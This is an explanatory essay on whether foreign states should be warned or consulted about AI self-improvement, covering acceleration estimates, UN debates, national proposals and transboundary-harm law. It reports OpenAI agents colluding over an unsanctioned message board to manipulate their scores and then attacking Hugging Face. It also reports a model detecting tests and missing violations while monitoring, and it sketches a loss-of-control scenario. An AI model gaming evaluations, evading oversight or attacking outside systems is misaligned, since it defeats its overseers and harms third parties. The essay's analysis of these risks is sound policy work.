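# Should Other States Have a Say in AI Self-Improvement That Carries Global Risk?

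## What is AI self-improvement, and why does its risk cross borders?

AI self-improvement means AI systems doing a substantial part of the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems. Until recently, people did nearly all of that work. They picked an idea, wrote the code, tried it on a small model, read the results and then trained a large one. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now hand much of it to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Both companies are American, but the dangers extend beyond the United States, and politicians elsewhere have started to ask for a say. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants an international agreement urgently, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026).

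The state of origin is the state on whose territory or under whose jurisdiction a risky activity takes place. An exposed state is one whose government neither authorises nor hosts the activity, but whose people could be harmed by it. The dispute is over what the state of origin owes exposed states before the activity goes ahead: information, a hearing, or a right to refuse.

### Assistance and the closed loop

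AI self-improvement takes many forms. In the mildest, researchers have the ideas and agents write the code. In the most extreme, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs, trains and tests its successor, the successor does the same, and people have little or no part. The *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, makes a similar distinction. It uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research and "recursive self-improvement" for a process that needs no human intervention.

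Across the whole range, more capable AI can do more research, and that research produces more capable AI. Whether this loop speeds up or peters out depends on what it runs short of. It could most obviously run short of computing power for experiments, or of the judgement to choose which experiments are worth running.

No AI system can yet develop its successor without people. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude already outperforms skilled people at some kinds of work when someone else sets the goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code run about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

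Choosing the goal is harder for the models. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged the best model's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This was a fairly easy test, since Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had erred.

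### How much of the work AI does today

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This is a crude measure because it counts quantity, and Claude's share of research is more informative. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). That share was below 1% in February.

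OpenAI's progress is patchier. In September, the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of multi-hour research tasks without help, but failing 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

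None of this directly measures how much faster the models themselves are improving. The best outside evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Over eleven weeks, METR's staff looked at Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025.

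Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, are growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other governments have the conclusion without much of the evidence for it.

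A doubling on the outside implies a good deal more on the inside. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this assessment, went through the arithmetic:

- Capability is the product of training compute and the efficiency of the algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old pace and capability grows twice as fast, efficiency has to grow more than twice as fast, at perhaps two to three times its old rate.
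- Finding more efficient algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress goes as the square root of labour times the square root of experimental compute. With compute held fixed, a speed-up of *s* then needs *s*² times the labour, which comes to between four and nine times.
- Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries faster, which pushes the figure to around ten.

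The equal weighting is a convenient assumption, and the result changes a lot if it is wrong. Still, Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve times, so the estimate is probably not wildly off. For other countries, the practical consequence is that a year of diplomacy now spans roughly two years of progress at the old rate.

The British government has heard much the same from its own experts. The AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on 29 November, and Burnham's office published it the next day. According to the letter's main figures, as listed in ai-monitor's German blog post *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), each OpenAI researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year.

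The figures on oversight are more worrying. About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts of their work, of which people read about 50. Using AI to check AI has its own problems. OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, recognised that it was being tested in 85% of the institute's runs, although the testers had tried to disguise them. When monitoring another model, it missed 19% of known violations, and 51% when it could also see that model's written reasoning.

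### How the harm reaches other countries

Transboundary harm is the legal term for harm that an activity in one state causes in another. In the textbook cases, something physical crosses the border, such as smoke or polluted river water. AI self-improvement could cause such harm through loss of control, misuse or a shift of power between states, though the evidence is stronger for some of these than for others.

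Loss of control would begin inside the developer's own systems. Thousands of agents would have access to the code and computing power they need for research. Training would have left some of them with an unintended tendency, such as getting a good score by whatever means work, and human reviewers would see too little of the agents' work to notice. Some of the agents would then get onto the internet, where they could reach a server in Nairobi as easily as one in Nevada. Self-improvement adds to the risk because the more work agents do on the next model, the more chances there are for a flaw to carry over into it.

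Much of this sequence has already happened once. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep separate coordinated for five days to manipulate their own scores, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah (2026), who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI that the agents had got round their test limits through an unsanctioned message board. According to ai-monitor's account of the letter, OpenAI found out when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

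Hugging Face is an American company, so the harm was mostly domestic, but the same route could have led to a foreign ministry or hospital just as easily. Another incident, disclosed in September, involved access to an Australian government database of health statistics. The Hugging Face attack did not require recursive self-improvement, and it was not a small version of permanently losing control. But it does show that a developer can find out from the victim what its own agents have been doing on someone else's network.

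AI can be misused even when it works as intended. Faster research brings forward abilities that help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the AI Security Institute raises the concern in its primer that this can happen faster than anyone can measure those abilities and build safeguards. A model with them can then reach the wrong hands through release, theft or a competitor's imitation, and the victims can be anywhere. Anthropic reported that in the first weeks of a defensive project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in some of the world's most important software, and the bottleneck became patching them. Every country that runs the software has the same vulnerabilities, and one that hears about the new ability late will also patch late, so even information alone is useful.

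AI self-improvement could suddenly shift power between states even if every system did what its owners wanted. Suppose companies in one country are a year ahead, and self-improvement turns that lead into several years' worth of progress. Their government could then have cyber weapons, intelligence analysis and military research that no other state can match. Rivals who see this coming have a motive to steal the models, sabotage the data centres or strike before the gap widens, and countries outside the contest would suffer from it too.

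This is the most speculative of the three dangers because it assumes that the lead compounds. Progress might instead stall for lack of chips, energy or new ideas, which Anthropic considers possible but unlikely. But a developer's safety work does less to reduce this danger than the other two, since a perfectly obedient system would, if anything, give its owner's government a larger advantage.

### Who decides, and who has to be told

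At present, the developer decides how to proceed with AI self-improvement, within the law of its home state. OpenAI says people still choose whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" a system, but those people are its own employees. Companies also use their most capable models internally for months before any public authority gets access, so a law that applies only at release comes too late to govern that use. Anthropic has asked for legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and its own steps in that direction have been voluntary.

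Anthropic's recent handling of one of its own rules shows how little of this other states have a right to receive. The rule is a capability threshold, a defined level of AI ability or AI-driven research speed that triggers a duty when crossed. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, it is crossed when the company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI automating that research rather than from growth in compute or other inputs.

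In August, Anthropic published a risk report that estimated AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR read a confidential version, which expressed more doubt about that estimate, and that METR derived a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. At the start of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it stated in its amended S-1 securities filing that it had done so. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

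An S-1 is the document a company files with American regulators before it sells shares to the public, and its readers are investors. Foreign governments could look it up like anyone else, but neither of the two conditions concerns them, and Anthropic set for itself the duties that follow from crossing the threshold.

Britain has a testing institute that works with these companies, but it depends largely on their goodwill. In September, Onwurah had to ask the government what reporting requirements applied to incidents like the Hugging Face attack. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. When another Commons committee asked about the gaps in METR's report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing material because it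 was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. Neither Onwurah nor White pointed to any procedure requiring Anthropic or the United States to tell Britain anything. It is harder to say whether general international law imposes such a duty.

### Notification, consultation and consent

Exposed states can have different degrees of say. The lowest is notification, in which the state of origin tells exposed states about a planned activity and its risks before anyone decides on it. Anthropic's filing would not count, since a company wrote it for investors and it concerned a threshold already met. White's worry about helping competitors applies in full even to notification, because the worry is about disclosure.

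Consultation adds a good-faith exchange, in which the state of origin must consider what exposed states say but need not follow it. If this duty had applied in November, the American government would have had to seriously consider British or Kenyan objections to Anthropic's next training run, but could then have let the run go ahead unchanged. The main drawback is delay, and how much that matters depends on whether competitors elsewhere are waiting too.

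Consent is agreement that the activity legally needs in order to go ahead. If every exposed state must agree, each has a veto, meaning it can stop the activity alone by withholding consent. If a majority vote in an international body is enough, the activity still needs consent, but no single state can block it.

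## What do governments ask for today, and what do others refuse?

Many governments now want a say in how AI develops, but few have asked for a say in whether a risky project goes ahead. In the UN General Assembly's General Debate, each country gives a speech on whatever concerns it most. In September 2026, AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Governments asked for measures ranging from incident reports to a UN treaty, and some wanted less regulation.

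### The Call for Control

Finland and Norway launched the most developed proposal on 21 September. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories ask for the following:

- Companies should have transparent safety procedures. These should include mandatory testing before deployment, and independent evaluators should get enough access to judge the risks.
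- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that can set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

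The testing demand would help exposed states only indirectly. A good test protects a hospital in Kenya no matter who runs the test, but the signatories don't specify who would get the results. Testing before deployment would also come too late to govern how a developer uses a model in its own research. Incident reports are useful, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, but they come even later and are no substitute for notification.

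The proposed institution comes closest to consultation. A threshold could be set at a certain speed of AI-driven research, and a meeting of states is an obvious place for a good-faith exchange. As the proposal is worded, though, the states would meet after a developer had crossed the threshold, so they would discuss what to do next rather than whether to cross it. That might be early enough if the threshold were low. The signatories don't propose giving the meeting the power to stop anything. They commit only to exploring the idea, and they never mention self-improvement.

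At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed, according to the Finnish president's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By 24 September, more than 27 heads of state and government had signed, according to *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) by AI Safety Connect, which campaigns for international cooperation on AI safety.

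The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the launch list. So the Call is mainly an appeal by states that would be exposed to the most advanced self-improvement, without the United States and China, where it would take place.

Teige (2026) reports in *Finland's AI Safety Push* that some of the biggest AI companies joined governments and researchers in Paris on 9 November in pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. In the accompanying declaration, the participants call the risks "inherently global" and accept that no state or company can manage all of them alone (published by the Dutch government as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026, and by the Canadian prime minister as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). This is most of the premise that an exposed state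 needs to claim a say. But the participants only pledged to share warnings, without giving other states a right to receive them.

### A voice in the rules

Poorer and smaller countries mostly asked to help write the rules. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued that AI will affect every state and so needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have a stake in the rules for developing and deploying AI. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects these and other statements from the week.

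The Democratic Republic of Congo made the complaint most directly. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards they had little part in making, according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dunya News. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, compared AI with climate change and said developing countries should have an equal voice on both.

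A say in the rules is different from a say in a decision. Even if every state, including Barbados, helped draft a treaty on how to test advanced models, an American developer could still begin a dangerous training run the next day without telling Barbados. States could use their voice in the drafting to seek a requirement for notification, or even consent, but they wouldn't be guaranteed either. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, went further than most by calling for a UN convention on AI, though a convention binds only the states that join it.

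Some of these claims rest on mineral supplies rather than exposure to risk. Lamola connected Africa's role to its critical minerals, and the Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, did the same with cobalt. A country that supplies the materials for AI infrastructure can bargain over the terms. Barbados has no such leverage, so its case depends entirely on the principle that those who bear a risk should have a say in it.

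Other governments worried more about missing out on AI than about being harmed by it. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took seriously the calls to "pace" frontier AI, meaning to slow it enough for safeguards to keep up. But he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He feared that a slowdown would let a few countries and companies control access to the technology, so that the states that created the risk would keep their lead while everyone else waited. This is a good objection to letting a small group decide who may develop what, but a much weaker one to notification, which doesn't restrict anyone's access.

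Nigeria was blunter. Its vice president, Kashim Shettima, delivered a speech for President Bola Tinubu that included the line "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia". The hopes behind it have some basis, since Reuters cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next decade under the right conditions. A catastrophe would cost far more than that, but a government that doubts one will happen will reasonably care more about the 4%.

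Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to regulation itself, arguing that government control over innovation gives some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. He promised not to regulate AI preemptively. His argument counts strongly against giving other states a veto, but it hardly applies to a duty to inform them.

India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to shape its own AI ecosystem and develop its own models. I think this right counts against foreign interference in what India builds, but it would also give India a reason to want a warning if an AI system built abroad could disrupt Indian networks.

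### The American refusal and the Chinese alternative

On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned of a danger that no country can contain alone, according to *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) in The News International. He also asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

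Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global governance structure. *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, also says that he offered to let America's allies and partners benefit from AI. He accepted that governments should talk about AI, but insisted that the talks must not "drift toward global governance".

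The United States had already refused in June, when Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global framework in favour of partnerships between free-market economies. *US rejects global AI governance* (2026), by the Indian news agency IANS, reports his argument that governments should approach AI as an opportunity rather than as something to restrict, and that a country's sovereignty depends on its ability to contribute to the next breakthroughs, which he called "innovation sovereignty".

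The strongest American argument is against delay. If AI brings large gains in medicine and growth, a slow international process means more deaths and less wealth everywhere, including in the countries that asked for it. But offering to share the benefits doesn't address other countries' complaints about the risks, just as cheap electricity from a new dam doesn't address a downstream village's worry that the dam might burst.

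Donald Trump denies that there is a serious risk to complain about, and has called concerns about AI a "hoax". If he is right, the United States has little to notify other states about. But the heads of two leading American developers disagreed at the same Security Council meeting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that badly managed AI could endanger humanity as a whole, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that people could lose control of the future to it. They have commercial reasons to make their technology sound powerful, but those reasons don't easily explain why they would ask the Security Council for safeguards against it.

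China's position sounds more favorable to exposed states. *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) in The Irish Times describes Beijing as open to international oversight within the UN. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council that every country should be free to choose its AI technology. He warned against "digital hegemony" and against blocs that force others to take sides, and he urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

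China's case is mainly about access and who makes the rules. The UN suits China because it can block Security Council resolutions, a power it wouldn't have in a group of American allies. Open models make other countries less dependent on American companies, but they can't be recalled if they turn out to be dangerous, and a state that publishes one doesn't normally ask its neighbours first. China's support for UN oversight would mean more to exposed states if it also offered to tell them when its developers were about to automate their own research.

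### Limits, standards and the Manchester Compact

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, has come closer than most governments to addressing self-improvement. The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that on 7 September he asked the countries that host AI development, or belong to its supply chains, to agree on what the technology must never do. A week later he wrote in an open letter that no company should "decide by itself which risks the world must accept". He wants host states to make companies report serious incidents, to verify what their models can do and to require checks on human rights, according to *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), a UN News article republished by Global Issues.

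In the same letter, Türk urged countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement until research has made it safe, according to Brakel (2026) in *We must pressure AI companies*. Brakel writes on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that wants binding controls on AI. Türk's request is to limit the activity, not to give other states a say in it. If the United States imposed the limit, people in other countries would be safer even if nobody had informed or consulted them.

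By default, the host state or the company itself would still decide when the research was good enough. AI Safety Connect and its co-signatories object that companies currently "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to open negotiations on a common threshold for self-improvement and on an authority able to verify it. This would give states exposed to the risk a part in setting the threshold, though not necessarily in each later decision about applying it.

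OpenAI's position is harder to classify. On 21 September, the day of the Finnish-Norwegian appeal, it published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which proposes common measurements, incident-reporting protocols and a mechanism for aligning national and international standards. OpenAI wants the United States to lead. In a separate policy statement, it promises to argue for compatible international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". On paper, this goes further than the Call for Control, which never mentions stopping.

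But OpenAI does not want its models to need a license from anyone. In June it published a policy blueprint, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Under it, the American government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". If OpenAI's own government would have no power to refuse, a foreign one presumably wouldn't either. States exposed to the risk would get better information that they could compare between companies.

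Amodei asked the Security Council for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do. Anthropic's redactions in the METR assessment show why this matters, since a notice is much less useful to states if they can't check it.

Britain's plan is the Manchester Compact, which Andy Burnham hopes to agree during the country's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), an announcement by the Prime Minister's Office, he sets out four principles:

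- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public hear about the risks from developers, who also report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second principle is the closest any of these governments has come to asking for notification. It covers risks as well as incidents, and Burnham, unlike the signatories of the Call, names recursive self-improvement as the tipping point he fears. But the principle sets no time limit, so a developer could tell governments about a risk before a training run, or a month after it had finished, and arguably comply either way. The AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and these could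 still add a time limit.

The G20 includes both the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that Britain needs both on board. But most exposed states don't belong to the G20, so Britain could settle the Compact with everyone able to cause the harm and still leave out most of those who might suffer it. Barbados and Pakistan are outside the group, and the Democratic Republic of Congo is represented only through the African Union.

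### Who hears first

Governments that share information about AI risks have so far chosen whom to tell. Three days after Kratsios's speech, following a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. *China and the U.S. agree* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Fortune, mentions no role for other states.

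There is a reasonable argument for keeping such a channel small. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese military networks, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an American attack, and a quick call could prevent a war. Rival nuclear powers need a quick way to talk more urgently than other states do, and a channel with 190 members would be slower and would leak.

Still, the channel weakens two arguments against telling other countries. It is hard to regard AI risk as a hoax while setting up a line to Beijing to deal with it. And if Washington can discuss incidents with its main competitor, fear of helping competitors can't be a decisive reason not to inform Kenya or Canada. The channel covers incidents rather than plans, so even China has no promise of full notification, and Kenya has no promise at all.

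The second example came on 5 December. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected.

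Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to those newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency heard about the discovery from the United States. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), the agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. It saw no immediate threat either.

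The secrecy was probably right. Publishing the methods would have helped attackers before anyone could replace the algorithms, and even a confidential warning to every government would soon have reached some of those attackers. But these are reasons to limit what people learn, and they don't settle who should hear first. Every country relies on this kind of cryptography, and replacing it takes years, so an early hint to start is valuable even without technical details. Moreover, the agency that gave the American warning also collects foreign intelligence, and it could exploit in other countries a weakness that its own side must patch.

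In this case the companies chose to inform the US government, which chose to inform the British government. A country without a close intelligence relationship with the United States had no comparable way to find out early. A law on the release of AI models would not have helped either, because the discovery came before any release. In September, Altman had asked the Security Council for secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share vulnerabilities, but no such channel was open to all states when his company needed one.

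### Has any government asked for a veto?

No government appears to have asked for the power to stop another country's project. The signatories of the Call for Control want states to meet, and Britain wants developers to disclose risks. None of the eleven governments that Jahangir and Hendrix quote asked for that power or for consent by majority vote. In a week when 128 delegations raised AI, one may have gone further without attracting attention, but it would have been an outlier.

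Some governments may want a veto but see no point in asking the United States for one, since it has refused much weaker demands. Others may not ask because they hope to host advanced AI themselves, and exposed states could then use the veto against them. I suspect countries like Nigeria don't ask mainly because they want more AI, and want it sooner. Only the first reason would make governments' silence a poor guide to what they want.

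## Does international law already oblige a state to warn and consult others?

Exposed states may already have a right to some of what they asked for in September. No treaty deals specifically with AI self-improvement, so a general duty to warn these states would have to come from customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states because states follow them and accept them as law. The relevant custom is the no-harm rule, which requires a state to do what it reasonably can to stop activities on its territory from causing serious damage in other states. Judges and arbitrators developed this rule in cases about fumes, mines, rivers and, most recently, the climate, without considering software.

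### Fumes and mines

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. An arbitral tribunal ruled in 1941 that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes such injury. The rule applied only if the case was "of serious consequence" and there was "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. The International Court of Justice (2025), the UN court that hears disputes between states, treats this ruling as the first recognition of the no-harm rule.

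The Trail Smelter tribunal held Canada responsible for the conduct of a privately owned smelter, which helps the case of states worried about OpenAI or Anthropic. The tribunal's standard of proof doesn't help them, because a state that wants a say before a training run has no injury to show. By 1941, the smelter's fumes had already caused damage that scientists had studied at length.

The Corfu Channel case of 1949 is more useful. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and nobody proved who laid them. The Court still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the minefield and had warned no one. It said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The International Law Commission is a UN body of jurists that writes down and develops international law. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary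 Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) describes this as one of the sources of the modern duty to notify, and notes that the Court derived the duty to warn from "elementary considerations of humanity".

Corfu Channel concerned a minefield, not pollution, so the duty to warn can't be purely environmental. If American officials learned that AI agents had escaped from a developer and were breaking into Kenyan hospitals, the case would support a duty to tell Kenya at once. It offers much less support for a duty to warn before a training run, because Albania knew about an actual minefield, while the officials would know only that something of the kind might happen.

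### Lac Lanoux and the refusal of a veto

Neither case settled whether a state must ask its neighbours before it acts. That question came up over Lac Lanoux, a lake in the French Pyrenees that drains through the river Carol into Spain, where farmers use the water for irrigation. France wanted to dam the lake, raise its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres and divert the water to another river to generate electricity. A tunnel would return the same quantity to the Carol upstream of the Spanish farmers. Spain argued that both an 1866 border treaty and general international law required France to get its agreement first.

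In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), a five-member arbitral tribunal considered whether France needed Spain's agreement to act on its own territory. If it did, and the two governments could not agree, France would lose the power to act because of another state's "unconditional and arbitrary opposition". The tribunal reasoned that this would give Spain a veto, and that only clear and convincing evidence could establish such a large restriction on sovereignty.

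The evidence was against a duty to obtain prior agreement. The first draft of a 1923 convention on hydraulic power made such agreement compulsory, but states rejected that wording. The 1866 treaty's requirement of notice did not give Spain a veto either. If the treaty's drafters had meant France to obtain Spain's agreement, they would hardly have needed to add that France must notify Spain of the project.

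But France did have to negotiate in good faith. The arbitrators said a state can break this duty by walking out of talks without justification, delaying abnormally, ignoring agreed procedures or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals and interests. France also couldn't avoid giving notice just by declaring its project harmless, because a state exposed to the effects is "the sole judge of its interests". By the same reasoning, Donald Trump's view that the risk from AI is a hoax would not be enough to excuse the United States from notifying other states, although the arbitrators were interpreting the 1866 treaty when they made this point about notice.

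France passed the test because it kept improving its offer. It first offered compensation, then the return of some of the water, then all of it, and finally a schedule that would send more water in the irrigation season. Spain's delegation refused to discuss the amounts because it objected to any diversion. After the award, the two countries still wrote the return of the water into the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government*. So a state that is denied a veto can still get most of what it needs if the other side is willing to bargain.

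The award has a weakness as a precedent for AI because Spain, as the Arbitral Tribunal remarked, never clearly claimed that the works carried an abnormal risk. A state exposed to the risks of AI could therefore argue that the arbitrators refused a veto over a harmless project and left open whether they would allow one over a project that could kill millions. This is a fair reading of the facts, but the tribunal's reasoning about sovereignty doesn't depend on them, because a state could use a veto arbitrarily whether the project was a harmless tunnel or a dangerous laboratory.

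Spain also feared that France, once it controlled the river's flow, could threaten to cut it off. The arbitrators answered that technology keeps giving states new means of breaking their promises, and that states had not yet been required to get permission from those they might threaten before having such means. They found no rule against a state putting itself in a position to seriously injure its neighbour. This comes close to ruling out a legal claim based on a shift of power. On this view, other states would have no right to be asked if self-improvement gave the American government cyber weapons that no rival could match, even though they would have good reason to be afraid.

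### What the 2001 articles would require

The International Law Commission turned these scattered rulings into nineteen articles on prevention. The articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who led the work as special rapporteur, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the General Assembly "took note" of them, and the Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* lists no treaty based on them. They bind a state only where they match customary international law. Still, the International Court of Justice quotes the commentary on them, which is the most complete account of what a duty to warn and consult would involve.

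A state's duty to warn and consult others depends on whether an activity carries a "risk of causing significant transboundary harm". This includes a high probability of significant harm and also "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which the Commission regards as typical of "ultrahazardous" activities. It excludes a very low probability of harm that is significant but not disastrous. The Commission gives no numbers, but a 1% chance that a developer's agents would take some foreign factories offline for a day would probably not qualify, whereas the same chance of crippling hospitals on several continents would. The test applies even if the states don't share a border.

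Suppose that the articles bound the United States, and that an American developer planned to hand most of its research to a new model. The government would have to do the following:

- It would have to authorise the work in advance. This applies to a major change in an existing activity as well as to a new one, and the Commission's examples of a major change include the large-scale use of new technology.
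- It would have to base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm abroad. The developer could write the assessment, but the government would have to appoint someone to evaluate it and accept responsibility for the conclusions.
- If the assessment showed a risk of significant harm, the government would have to notify the exposed states and send them the technical information behind it. It would then have to wait up to six months for their replies before deciding.
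- If any of those states asked, it would have to consult them in good faith on how to prevent the harm or reduce the risk.

American practice falls short at the first step because developers decide for themselves when to use a model to do research, and OpenAI's policy blueprint would not change this. Anthropic's risk report and METR's review of it would be a good start on the assessment, but METR's conclusions do not bind any government.

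The six-month wait would be the hardest step for a developer to accept. At the pace METR estimated, six months brings about as much progress as a year did at the old rate. Exposed states could reply sooner, and a government could notify them of a research programme rather than of each model, but a company whose competitors were not waiting would still strongly object.

In the consultations, states would look for an "equitable balance of interests". They would weigh factors including the size of the risk, the means of preventing or repairing the harm, the value of the activity to the state of origin, the cost of prevention and whether the work could be done another way. For AI, I expect repair to matter most, because nobody knows how to recall a model that has copied itself onto servers around the world, whereas France could have given Spain its water back.

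States must also consider the standards that the exposed state applies to its own comparable activities. China could hardly insist that American developers keep people in charge of research if it didn't require the same of its own developers. It also matters whether exposed states are willing to share the cost of prevention, so a country that offered expert testers would have a stronger case for extra safeguards than one that only objected.

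If the talks failed, the state of origin could go ahead. The Commission follows Lac Lanoux and says that any other rule would amount to a veto. The state would still have to take the other states' interests into account. Any party to a dispute could also call for an impartial fact-finding commission, whose recommendations the parties would have to consider in good faith but would not have to accept.

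Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, an exception American companies would certainly use. White's refusal to give British MPs the missing parts of METR's report would fit it well. But the International Law Commission calls the exception narrow, and the state must still provide as much as it can, such as a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the harm. Anthropic could keep its training methods secret, but the United States could not use that secrecy as a reason to tell Kenya nothing.

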